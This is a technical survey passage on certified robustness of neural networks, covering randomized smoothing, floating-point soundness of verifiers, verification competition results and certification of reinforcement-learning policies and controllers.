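The better base models are also slower. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) report that certifying one ImageNet photograph took 3.0 minutes with plain smoothing and 25.6 minutes with diffusion denoising. DensePure, which uses more denoising steps, took 36.5 minutes and had the highest certified accuracy they list, 67.0% at radius 1.0 and 42.2% at 2.0. At 25.6 minutes each, 10,000 photographs would take about six months on one machine. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per certificate with a fixed σ and 23 seconds with their own method.

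Several methods gain speed by weakening the guarantee. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. They treat most of the network as linear near the input, calculate roughly how noise would spread through it, and sample from the resulting distribution of answers. Their confidence limit accounts for sampling error but not for error in the linear approximation. At σ = 0.5 the noise is fairly large, so the true votes could differ from the estimated ones, and the result is not a strict certificate.

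The same problem affects two other recent results. Emmanouilidis and colleagues report 78.2% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, but they estimate how fast their network's output can change instead of proving a limit. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds noise inside the network and reports 55.6% at radius 0.5 on ImageNet. Its radii assume a Lipschitz constant of 2, but one of its propositions gives both 4 and 2 for the same component. With a constant of 4, the radii would be half as large.

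Denoising becomes less reliable as the noise grows. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes part of the drop in accuracy at large radii to diffusion models' errors in estimating the noise, which leave the classifier with images unlike those it was trained on. Retraining the classifier on such images raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

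### The dimension problem

All these radii are L2 distances, and changing each of d values by ε produces an L2 distance of ε√d. Changing every value by 8/255 therefore produces a distance of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 on an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values. An L2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet covers changes of only a third of a brightness step in every value. Changes to fewer pixels can be larger, and Cohen and colleagues estimate that a radius of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

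On CIFAR-10, smoothing therefore compares well with bound propagation at small L-infinity radii and badly at larger ones. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers every L-infinity change of 2/255. After some extra training on noisy images, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at that radius, with 91.2% accuracy on unaltered images. Ladner and colleagues verified 66.04% at 2/255 for a standard network with 83.54% accuracy on unaltered images. Smoothing gave nearly the same certified accuracy with far fewer errors on unaltered images, although its base model was much larger and was trained on many more images. For changes of 8/255, Sun and colleagues used smoothing to certify 8.83% of images at an L2 radius of 1.75, compared with 35.49% for the verified network.

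A different kind of noise might seem a better match for L-infinity changes, but three papers from 2020 show that it would help little. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, assume that the noise is independent and identically distributed for each value, symmetric and continuous, with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base model that adds up all the input values and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, whereas changing every value by ε shifts the sum by εd. With σ = 0.5 on an ImageNet photograph, the noise in the sum is about 194, and one brightness step in every value shifts it by 590. A certificate has to allow for such a base model, so its L-infinity radius can be at most

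σ/(2√(2d)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB)

for any pA of at least one half. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, this is about 0.73 of a brightness step. Gaussian noise already achieves 0.42, so no other noise of this kind could even double the radius.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) drop the assumption of independence in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They consider any noise that protects every base model whose top two answers differ in probability by more than a fixed gap. For a fixed L-infinity radius, the variance of the noise on at least 99% of the input values must grow in proportion to d. They conclude that certifying an L2 radius with Gaussian noise and dividing it by √d is close to the best smoothing can do.

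*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result, which allows the noise distribution to depend on the input. The L-infinity radius still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, assuming that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the base model's answers and that, for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base model can distinguish them despite the noise. The theorem concerns two classes but also covers the usual certificates for many classes, which bound the probabilities of the top two answers separately.

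Either assumption might be relaxed. A certificate could use more information about the base model, though Yang and colleagues note that an existing method that does this is about 100 times slower. The second assumption is stricter than many tasks require, because a classifier seldom needs to tell apart two photographs that differ in a single pixel, even though their L-infinity distance can be 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. Making a picture four times as wide and high multiplies √d by four, but averaging blocks of 16 pixels also divides the noise by four. If a task depends only on coarse patterns, σ could therefore grow with √d and the L-infinity radius need not shrink. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) similarly adds noise in a lower-dimensional space that leaves out directions in which the data hardly vary.

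For ImageNet at 8/255, the classifier would have to rely almost entirely on coarse patterns. An L2 radius of 12.2 requires σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer. Averaging blocks of 16 by 16 pixels would reduce the noise to 0.2 but leave a picture only 14 pixels wide, which is unlikely to be enough for near-unanimous votes among 1,000 classes.

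## Does a proof about the network hold for the deployed system?

Bound propagation, branch and bound, and Lipschitz certificates all treat a network as a function on the real numbers. The deployed program uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. A certificate can therefore be correct for the real-valued network and still fail for the deployed program. It can also be wrong because the verifier has a bug.

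### The order of addition

Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it gets

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

although in real arithmetic both answers are 1. In single precision, the 32-bit format, the same thing already happens at 2²⁴. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

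Each unit in a network adds up many products, often thousands, and the network's definition does not fix the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors and then combines the partial results. The order can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size, and on some systems it varies from run to run, so the same network can return slightly different scores for the same input.

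### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can return for a given input. The program can return different outputs for the same input when the order of addition varies.

Careful verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so interval propagation always encloses the exact output. But this interval can miss the value the deployed program returns. A verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 never has to round and gets the interval [1, 1], while a program that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision returns 0. If the verifier follows the program's order, it first gets [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] for 2⁵³ + 1, because no double-precision number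 lies between these two bounds. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the program's answer, 0.

Szász and colleagues proved that this difficulty is general. Interval propagation is practically sound if the program always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the program may use any order, some orders in the verifier give bounds that are too narrow. A lower bound is safe if the verifier uses the order that gives the program's smallest possible result. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give that result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the right order is NP-hard in general. CROWN and similar methods have the same weakness because, for a plain sum of constants, they reduce to interval arithmetic.

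The practical danger is that someone can build a network to behave differently in different environments. Szász and colleagues made several such versions of an MNIST classifier. One classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when a GPU processed them ten at a time, but only 0.11% when the same GPU processed them one at a time. The environment triggers the change regardless of the images, so testing in the wrong environment would not reveal it.

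Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. A practically sound verifier should have refused to certify any image. All eight did so on the easiest of three networks sensitive to the order of addition. Four did so on the next, and Szász and colleagues attribute those four successes to luck, such as unusually wide intervals. None did so on the hardest, or on a network sensitive to precision. The result for the hardest network is less alarming because, although the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow its bad behaviour, the network behaved normally in all eight environments the researchers tried.

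### Networks that nobody has tampered with

Ordinary networks are much less exposed. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested an existing certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It certifies an input if the winning score leads every other score by more than Lε, where ε is the L2 radius and L is an upper bound on how fast the lead can change. Since the certifier does not round, a false certificate would have to come from rounding in the network. L usually overstates how sensitive the network is, which leaves some room for rounding error but does not rule out false certificates.

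False certificates do occur, but in these tests they appeared only at very small radii. Murray collected 30 for each of three normally trained classifiers running in single precision (for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures). The inputs were chosen to lie close to a decision boundary, and the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard radii for these classifiers are 0.141 to 0.3, at least 70,000 times larger. At the standard radii, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificate among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. This does not prove that none exist, but it is the result to expect, because most certified images pass the check by a wide margin and the rounding errors are tiny.

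Rounding errors matter more if an adversary chooses the weights. Murray altered the same classifiers so that rounding errors grew enormously while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 MNIST images at the standard radius, and the attack refuted 24 of these certificates. For CIFAR-10, the attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. The certifier cannot distinguish the altered networks from the originals because it does not account for rounding.

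For a developer who certifies their own network in single or double precision, rounding is a minor risk if the margins are large. An inspector who receives the weights from someone with a reason to cheat can't ignore it. Complete verifiers also need more care than Lipschitz certifiers because they accept any positive margin, however small.

### Adding rounding error to the bound

One repair is to prove a limit on the rounding error and subtract it from the margin. A larger Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because rounding can move the output by a fixed step however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and requires

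M − Lε − E₀ − E₁ > 0

Here M is the lead that the program computes at the original input, E₀ bounds the rounding error in that lead, and E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at any input within ε. The exact lead at the original input is at least M − E₀. Moving to the altered input lowers the exact lead by at most Lε, and rounding can make the computed lead there lower by at most another E₁. With M = 1, L = 2 and ε = 0.3, E₀ + E₁ must be below 0.4.

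Murray computes the error limits layer by layer, since each layer magnifies the error it receives and adds some of its own. When a program adds n products, the new error is at most

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of their absolute values, apart from a minute extra term for numbers close to zero. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, so for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image the factor is about 0.02%. This limit holds for every order of addition, which removes the difficulty that Szász and colleagues found. The method also has to prove that no number grows too large for the format.

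The table gives certified accuracy in single precision. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten the error limits.

| Task and L2 radius | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
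| Handwritten characters, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Certified accuracy falls by about a percentage point or less on three tasks, but by more than half on CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, and a CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as the change the network has to withstand, compared with 35 times for handwritten characters. The size of the network doesn't explain the difference, because the network for handwritten characters has the same design as the one for CIFAR-10.

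Checking an input takes a few milliseconds. The method so far covers only fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is common for large models, Murray's certifier proved nothing. In this format u is 2⁻¹¹, so for 3,072 products the factor above is about 3.5, and the possible error is larger than the sum itself.

### Changing the program instead

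A developer can also make the deployed program easier to reason about by using fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/1024. Adding these numbers is exact unless the total leaves the permitted range, so the order of addition no longer matters. The rounding error in multiplication has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention this as a route to practical soundness. However, the developer must choose the range and step in advance. A coarse step changes the network and may make it less accurate, and the proof must then be about the changed network.

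The other option is to keep floating-point numbers but fix the order of every sum. Interval propagation is then practically sound if the verifier follows the same order. However, the program can no longer rearrange sums to suit the hardware, which can make it slower. The verifier also needs to know every detail of the environment, and the certificate may no longer hold after a change of chip, library version or batch size. Szász and colleagues expect that practically sound verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the environment, because covering every possible one would take too much computation.

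### Wrong answers from verifiers

All of this assumes that the verifier works as intended. In the main track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results and 2,637 correct ones for NeuralSAT, and one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN. The count of incorrect results covers both false proofs and claims of a violation that came without a valid counterexample, meaning an allowed input that breaks the specification. A newcomer called Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

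Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 were on the sentence classifiers and eight on SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to expose false proofs. α,β-CROWN's only error was also on SoundnessBench. It settled 59 of the 60 problems there, compared with 53 for Vibecheck, but the penalty for that error put it second on the benchmark.

Floating-point arithmetic also complicates judging these cases. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. This could make a true specification look false, and one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample might both count as correct. Under the 2026 rule, the input must lie inside the input set, with no tolerance. The judges run it through the network on a CPU, using a fixed version of a standard program, and compare the output with the specification.

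Suppose the specification requires an output below 2.5. If the reference run gives 2.5 or more, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If it gives 2.49995, which is within the tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets full points because its own run may have rounded differently, but tools that reported a proof lose no points. The tolerance applies only to the output. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run is also a floating-point calculation, so a counterexample very close to the limit could get a different verdict on another system.

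### Hidden counterexamples

A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a violation. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every property of the competition's small vision transformers, but the organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's perfect score in 2026 was on the same benchmark. This is a reason for caution, especially since ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere, though it does not show that ACT was wrong on this benchmark.

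*SoundnessBench* avoids the problem by using networks with known faults. It trains small networks to misclassify one planted point near each of several chosen inputs and to resist attacks everywhere else. It keeps a planted point only if strong attacks fail to find it, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. The original benchmark has 206 such points in 26 networks. It also includes problems with no planted point, so that developers can't assume every specification is false.

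α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both "proved" all nine false specifications on one of these networks. The bug was in a software library that both tools use to compute bounds. It concerned average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring windows always sit exactly side by side, and silently returned wrong bounds when they did not. Its developers have since fixed this. Agreement between the two tools would have been poor evidence for either proof, because both relied on the same faulty code. The 2023 version of Marabou also gave false proofs, probably because of how it interacted with an outside solver, while PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none.

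*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every specification in the competition's 2025 edition of the benchmark was false, so any reported proof probably meant a bug. The 2026 edition was less predictable, with five tools proving 14 specifications each and α,β-CROWN finding violations of 45 others. A tool that passes may still have bugs, since the benchmark tests only the kinds of layer in its networks.

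### Proofs that a program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but when most verifiers report that a property holds, they give no evidence for it. A proof-producing verifier records its argument so that a separate program can check it. For branch and bound, the record could list the pieces of the problem and, for each piece, the multipliers that make its lower bound positive. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover the whole input set and repeat the arithmetic in exact fractions. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be far shorter than the verifier and needs no GPU.

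Such records can be very long, because branch and bound may examine hundreds of thousands of pieces. Existing proof-producing methods also work only with particular verifiers, as *SoundnessBench* points out, so they cannot check results from most other tools. Ladner and colleagues make it a long-term goal of the competition to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a specification holds.

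Another approach is to verify the certifier's own code, which is realistic for Lipschitz certificates because the calculation is so short. The certifier that Murray tested had been verified this way but still issued false certificates, because its correctness theorem assumed that the network computes with exact real numbers. The theory behind Murray's replacement accounts for rounding and has been verified in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, but the replacement itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python.

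## What changes when the policy acts over many steps?

A certificate for a network covers one output at a time, but a controller's action affects its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly competition for verifying machines controlled by neural networks. One of its problems is VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot every second to climb, descend or do nothing. For most advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. Three tools proved that an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second keeps at least 100 feet of vertical distance from the intruding aircraft for ten seconds if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. The aircraft does not keep that distance if the pilot always picks the worst permitted acceleration. Both cases use the same networks, so bounds on the networks'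 outputs alone cannot show whether the aircraft will keep its distance.

Failure probabilities also accumulate. If a policy has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

Without independence, the only general upper limit is the sum of the chances of failure at each step, which is 1 here and so rules nothing out. Independence is especially doubtful with an adversary, who can watch an episode and wait to attack until a wrong action would do the most damage.

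### The state-adversarial decision process

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding what it does. Researchers usually describe its environment as a Markov decision process, which has states s, actions a, a reward r(s, a) for each step, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each possible next state. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues added an adversary who tampers with what the policy observes. For each state s, a set B(s) contains everything the adversary may show in its place. Each step of this state-adversarial process has three parts:

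1. The adversary picks an observation ŝ from B(s).
2. The policy chooses an action a after seeing ŝ.
3. The environment pays r(s, a) and draws the next state from P(s′ | s, a).

The reward and the next state depend on the true state, since the adversary corrupts only the sensors.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) gives a small example. The state starts at 1, the next state is s + a plus noise with mean zero, and the reward is s + a. The policy uses its observation as its action, and the adversary may shift each observation by up to 0.5. Ignoring the noise, the total reward over two steps without interference is 2 + 4 = 6. If the adversary subtracts 0.5 each time, the first action is 0.5 with a reward of 1.5, and the second is 1 with a reward of 2.5. The total is then 4, the lowest that any allowed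 adversary can cause in two steps.

The worst-case error in the state grows quickly with the length of the episode. Each action differs by at most 0.5 from the one the policy would choose if it saw the true state. But each step doubles the existing error in the state and adds at most 0.5, so after ten steps the state can be 511.5 away from where it would have been without the adversarial inputs.

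Researchers certify three things about such a process. One is that the action stays the same for every observation in B(s). If this holds in every state that a deterministic policy visits, the adversary has no effect on the episode. But a policy with a few discrete actions has to switch between them somewhere, and near the switch a tiny change in the observation can alter its choice. In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) measured how close the scores of the two best actions came during 10,000 episodes of CartPole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The smallest gap was zero for policies trained in the usual ways and at most about 0.0002 for their own policies.

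Changing an action may do no harm, because two actions with equal scores should be about equally good. A second kind of guarantee therefore requires only that the expected total reward stay above a set minimum under every allowed adversary. That average can be high even if disasters occasionally happen, so a third kind requires that the policy never reach an unsafe state, from any allowed start and under any allowed adversary.

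### Worst-case Q-values and learned models

Many policies use a Q-network, which predicts the total future reward, or Q-value, of each available action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL, a method that Lütjens, Everett and How published in 2020. CARRL uses bound propagation to find a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all states within a fixed distance of the observation, then picks the action with the highest lower bound. If the network predicts 10 for accelerating and 8 for braking, but the lower bounds are 3 and 6, CARRL brakes.

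CARRL needs no equations for the environment, but it bounds the network's prediction of the reward, and that prediction may be wrong. It also treats each decision separately, so it gives no guarantee about an episode in which the adversary interferes repeatedly.

CAROL, the method of Yang and colleagues, covers several steps. It learns a second network that predicts the next state and reward, then passes sets of values through the policy and this model in turn. Starting from a sampled state, the program does the following:

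1. It enlarges the set of possible states to include every observation the adversary may show.
2. It bounds the policy's actions over the enlarged set.
3. It uses the model to bound the next state and the reward, with an allowance for the model's error.
4. It adds the lowest possible reward to a running total and returns to step 1.

The certified reward is the average total over many starts. In the two-step example, interval arithmetic gives a range of 4 to 8 for the total, and the lower end is exact. CAROL also computes these bounds during training and penalises the policy when its guaranteed reward falls too far below its ordinary reward.

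The guarantee assumes that the randomness in the environment does not depend on the state or the action. It also assumes that at each step the model's error stays within the allowance with probability at least 1 − δ. Over T steps that probability may fall to (1 − δ)^T, so the theorem subtracts

(1 − (1 − δ)^T) × C

from the computed reward, where C is a constant, along with a correction for sampling. The experiments use δ = 0.1. At ten steps the deduction is already 65% of C, and the certified rewards in the paper are the values before any deduction.

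Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated walking and hopping robots. They trained the policies against changes of 0.05 or 0.075 in each state value but certified them only against changes of 1/255, or about 0.004. Even so, the bounds became poor by 10 steps for the four-legged robot Ant and by 20 for HalfCheetah, whereas a standard episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. The same policies did well under attack. With changes of up to 0.05 at every step, Ant's average reward over full episodes fell only from 5,697 to 5,362. When the same learning method was used without CAROL's robustness term, the reward fell from 4,052 to 406. The certificates guarantee little of CAROL's measured performance, partly because the bounds loosen with every step.

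### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi extended randomised smoothing from single inputs to whole episodes in 2021. Policy smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. By playing many episodes, a program estimates how often the total reward, called the return, reaches a given level. The adversary has a single L2 budget τ for the episode:

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_T‖²) ≤ τ

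where δₜ is the change to the observation at step t. If the return is at least C with probability p when nobody interferes, then under any such adversary it is at least C with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

The formula is the same as for a single input, with τ as the length of the change, but it is harder to prove. In an episode, the noise at one step affects the action and so the next state, and the adversary can choose the next change in response. The noisy observations therefore may not form a Gaussian cloud around a fixed centre, unlike noisy copies of an image. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier method, CROP, handles only adversaries that do not adapt in this way. Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that, in the worst possible environment, adapting gives the adversary no advantage over using the whole budget to change one number in the first observation.

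Lower bounds on the probability of reaching several scores can be combined into a lower bound on the expected return. CartPole gives one point for each step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. Suppose a smoothed policy scores at least 100 in 99% of episodes and 200 in 90%. Its expected return is then at least 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.90 = 189. Under an attack of size τ = σ, the guaranteed probabilities fall to 0.908 and 0.611, which gives a certified return of 152. With τ = 2σ, the certified return is 86.

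Estimating from a finite number of episodes lowers the bound further. With 10,000 episodes and 99% confidence, a standard lower confidence limit is 1.6 percentage points below each observed frequency. If a policy won all 10,000 episodes, the lower limit on its win rate would be 98.4% without an adversary and only 87% against an adversary whose budget equals σ.

Policy smoothing requires no equations for the environment, but the trial episodes must come from the environment in which the policy will operate. It also assumes a weaker adversary than one who gets a new budget at each step. Changing every observation by an L2 distance of 0.1 over T steps uses a total budget of 0.1 × √T, which is 1.4 over 200 steps and 10 over 10,000. A certificate with a fixed total budget τ therefore allows smaller changes per step as episodes get longer.

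Mu and colleagues compute the bound directly from the returns instead of splitting them into levels. They report higher certified returns on CartPole and on Freeway, an Atari video game, although the advantage shrinks as σ grows. Their method also covers L1 budgets, which limit the sum of all the changes, and adversaries who replace a limited number of the policy's actions.

### Certified return and return under attack

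CAMP, a method by Wang and colleagues, trains policies for smoothing. It widens the gap between the scores of the two best actions, so noise changes the chosen action less often. Wang and colleagues certified each policy from 10,000 noisy episodes. The largest gain came on a version of CartPole where each observation contains five successive readings of four numbers. With σ = 0.4 and total budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, CAMP's policies had twice the certified return of policies trained only with noise. The gains were smaller on Atari games, where each observation is an 84-by-84-pixel image.

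The Atari budgets are also tiny. The largest in the attack experiments is an L2 distance of 89 brightness steps over the whole game. Changing all 7,056 pixels of a single frame by one step gives a distance of √7,056 = 84.

Wang and colleagues also attacked their policies in 1,000 episodes for each setting, and the average returns were higher than the certified ones. One reason is that the attacks used their budget from the first step onwards, instead of saving it for the steps where a wrong action would reduce the return the most. The gap therefore reflects weak attacks as well as loose bounds.

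An expected return can still look good when a policy occasionally fails badly. Li, Panda and Xiang instead certify the quantity

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the return and β is a negative number that sets how strongly bad outcomes count. If R is 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, the expected return is 9, but with β = −0.6 this measure is only 3.8.

The experiments computed bounds for Lunar Lander (eight state values, σ = 0.05), CartPole (four values, σ = 0.2) and a machine-repair task (one wear value between 0 and 10, σ = 0.5). Moderate risk aversion during training usually raised the certified bounds, even those on the ordinary expected return. On Lunar Lander, the bounds improved as the risk parameter β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and got worse at −0.8. The reason may be similar to what happens in the repair task, where a good policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold.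 A cautious policy sets a lower threshold, so a misread sensor is less likely to change the decision, but a policy that is too cautious wastes money on early repairs.

The paper reports no returns under attack, so there is nothing to compare its bounds with. The derivation also assumes that the adversary alters only the first observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's result suggests that this assumption is harmless for L2 budgets, since the new measure also depends on an average over episodes. The size of the budgets is a bigger concern. The Lunar Lander budgets go up to 1, but a budget of 0.2 is already four times σ, at which the smoothing formula reduces a probability of 98.4% to 3%. Over most of the tested range, any valid bound of this kind must therefore be close to the lowest return the task allows.

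### Reachable sets

Proving that no unsafe state occurs requires tracking where the system can go. If engineers know the equations of the machine (the "plant" in control engineering), a verifier can track a whole set of states at once. It bounds the network's commands over the set of possible starting states, uses the equations to enclose every state that can occur before the next command, and repeats. If none of these sets touches the unsafe region, the system is safe up to the last step computed, provided that the equations are correct and any disturbances stay within stated limits.

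The enclosure from one step is the starting set for the next, so looseness compounds. If an over-approximation widens by 10% at every step, it is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, times as wide after 50 steps. Interval arithmetic can widen the bounds much faster. For example, if a state x is between −1 and 1, the controller returns a = −0.5x, and the next state is x + a, then the true next state is 0.5x and the range halves at every step. Interval arithmetic treats a and x as independent and gives [−1, 1] + [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the true range is about ±0.001 and the computed one is about ±58.

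Verifiers avoid much of this error by keeping each command as a formula in the state. CROWN-Reach, built by developers of α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds for the network with Taylor models (polynomials with an error interval) for the plant's motion. It can also split the set of starting states and follow the pieces in parallel.

In the 2026 competition, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 problems, each with two to twelve state values. No network had more than 1,000 units, far fewer than verifiers can handle when they check a network on its own. The table gives some of the results.

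| Task | State values | Control steps | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 50 | All four tools, 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 50 | CORA in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach in 135 seconds, CORA in 412 |
| The same robot, trained on sets of states | 4 | 30 | All four tools, 2.3 to 33 seconds |
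| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | None |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | None for the full starting set |

The number of state values does not explain which problems are hard to verify. The spacecraft has only four and behaved well in simulations, but the set of possible states computed by the tool CORA "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that depends nonlinearly on distance. Another tool, JuliaReach, found a proof after halving the range of starting speeds. The cart gets a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 steps. CORA succeeded on the cart only after shrinking the range of each of its four starting values to 40%, which leaves 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original starting set.

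Training affects how hard a controller is to verify, as it does for image classifiers. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary robot controller and only 25 for the one trained on sets.

### Conditions checked once over a region

A reachable set covers a fixed number of steps. A Lyapunov function can cover all future steps without following them one at a time. It assigns each state x a number V(x), which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Let g(x) be the state that follows x when the controller acts. If

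V(g(x)) < V(x)

for every x in a suitable region other than the target, the number keeps falling and the system settles at the target. In the example above, g(x) = 0.5x. With V(x) = x², the next value is 0.25x², which is smaller than x² for every x except zero. This one line proves that the state never leaves [−1, 1], however long the system runs, whereas the interval calculation had lost track of it within ten steps.

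V can fall even as the state leaves the region that the verifier checked. Suppose V(x) = x₁² + x₂² and the verifier has checked the square where both values lie between −1 and 1. A step from (1, 1) to (1.27, 0) lowers V from 2 to 1.61 but ends outside the square. The guarantee should therefore cover only the states with V(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is small enough that they all fit inside the square. For example, ρ = 1 gives a disc of radius 1.

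Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input sets, so Li and colleagues rewrite the condition to require that, for every x in the box, either V(x) > ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box. If V had to decrease throughout the box, verification would often fail even when a valid guarantee exists. They also allow a small tolerance around the target, where the decrease is too small for a verifier to confirm.

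The same approach works when the adversary can perturb the input again at every step. If the controller receives x + δ, with δ between −0.1 and 0.1, the next state is 0.5x − 0.5δ, whose size is at most 0.5|x| + 0.05. This is smaller than |x| whenever |x| exceeds 0.1. The adversary can keep the state from settling at exactly zero, but the state always moves towards the range from −0.1 to 0.1 and never leaves it once inside.

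If the goal is only to avoid unsafe states, a barrier function is enough. This is a function h that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. The verifier has to prove that whenever h(x) is at most zero, h is also at most zero at the next state. This guarantees that no sequence of steps leads from a starting state to an unsafe one. In the example with the adversary, h(x) = |x| − 1 proves that a state starting in [−1, 1] stays there, since the next state's absolute value is at most 0.55.

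The hard part is finding V or h. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network as the function, search for states that violate the condition, add them to the training data and retrain. The verifier must then bound the controller, the plant and two copies of the function together. It usually splits the region into small boxes, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. Failing to find a suitable function does not show that the system is unsafe.

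### Dependence on the environment model

Closed-loop proofs can depend on seemingly minor details in the environment model. One problem in the competition is a pendulum whose controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the system meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, supports only controllers that update continuously, and with continuous updates the same network with the same equations of motion violates the specification.

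The controllers in these problems also receive the state as a short list of numbers. To verify a car that steers from camera images, engineers would need a formula for what the camera shows in every state, which is much harder to write than the laws of motion. In a game such as Go, the environment includes an opponent, and a worst-case proof has to cover every legal reply. Policy smoothing uses trial episodes instead of equations, but its certified limit applies only under the conditions of those trials. If the road surface or the opponent's strategy changes, the returns may follow a different distribution.

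## What could be certified about a language model?

Formal specifications for language models are narrow because nobody has a formula for a harmful answer, whereas engineers can describe the unsafe states of a pendulum or an aircraft with one. A verifier might try to prove that the most likely next token stays the same, that a reply follows a given format, or that a classifier keeps giving a prompt the same label, but a harmful reply can meet any of these requirements.

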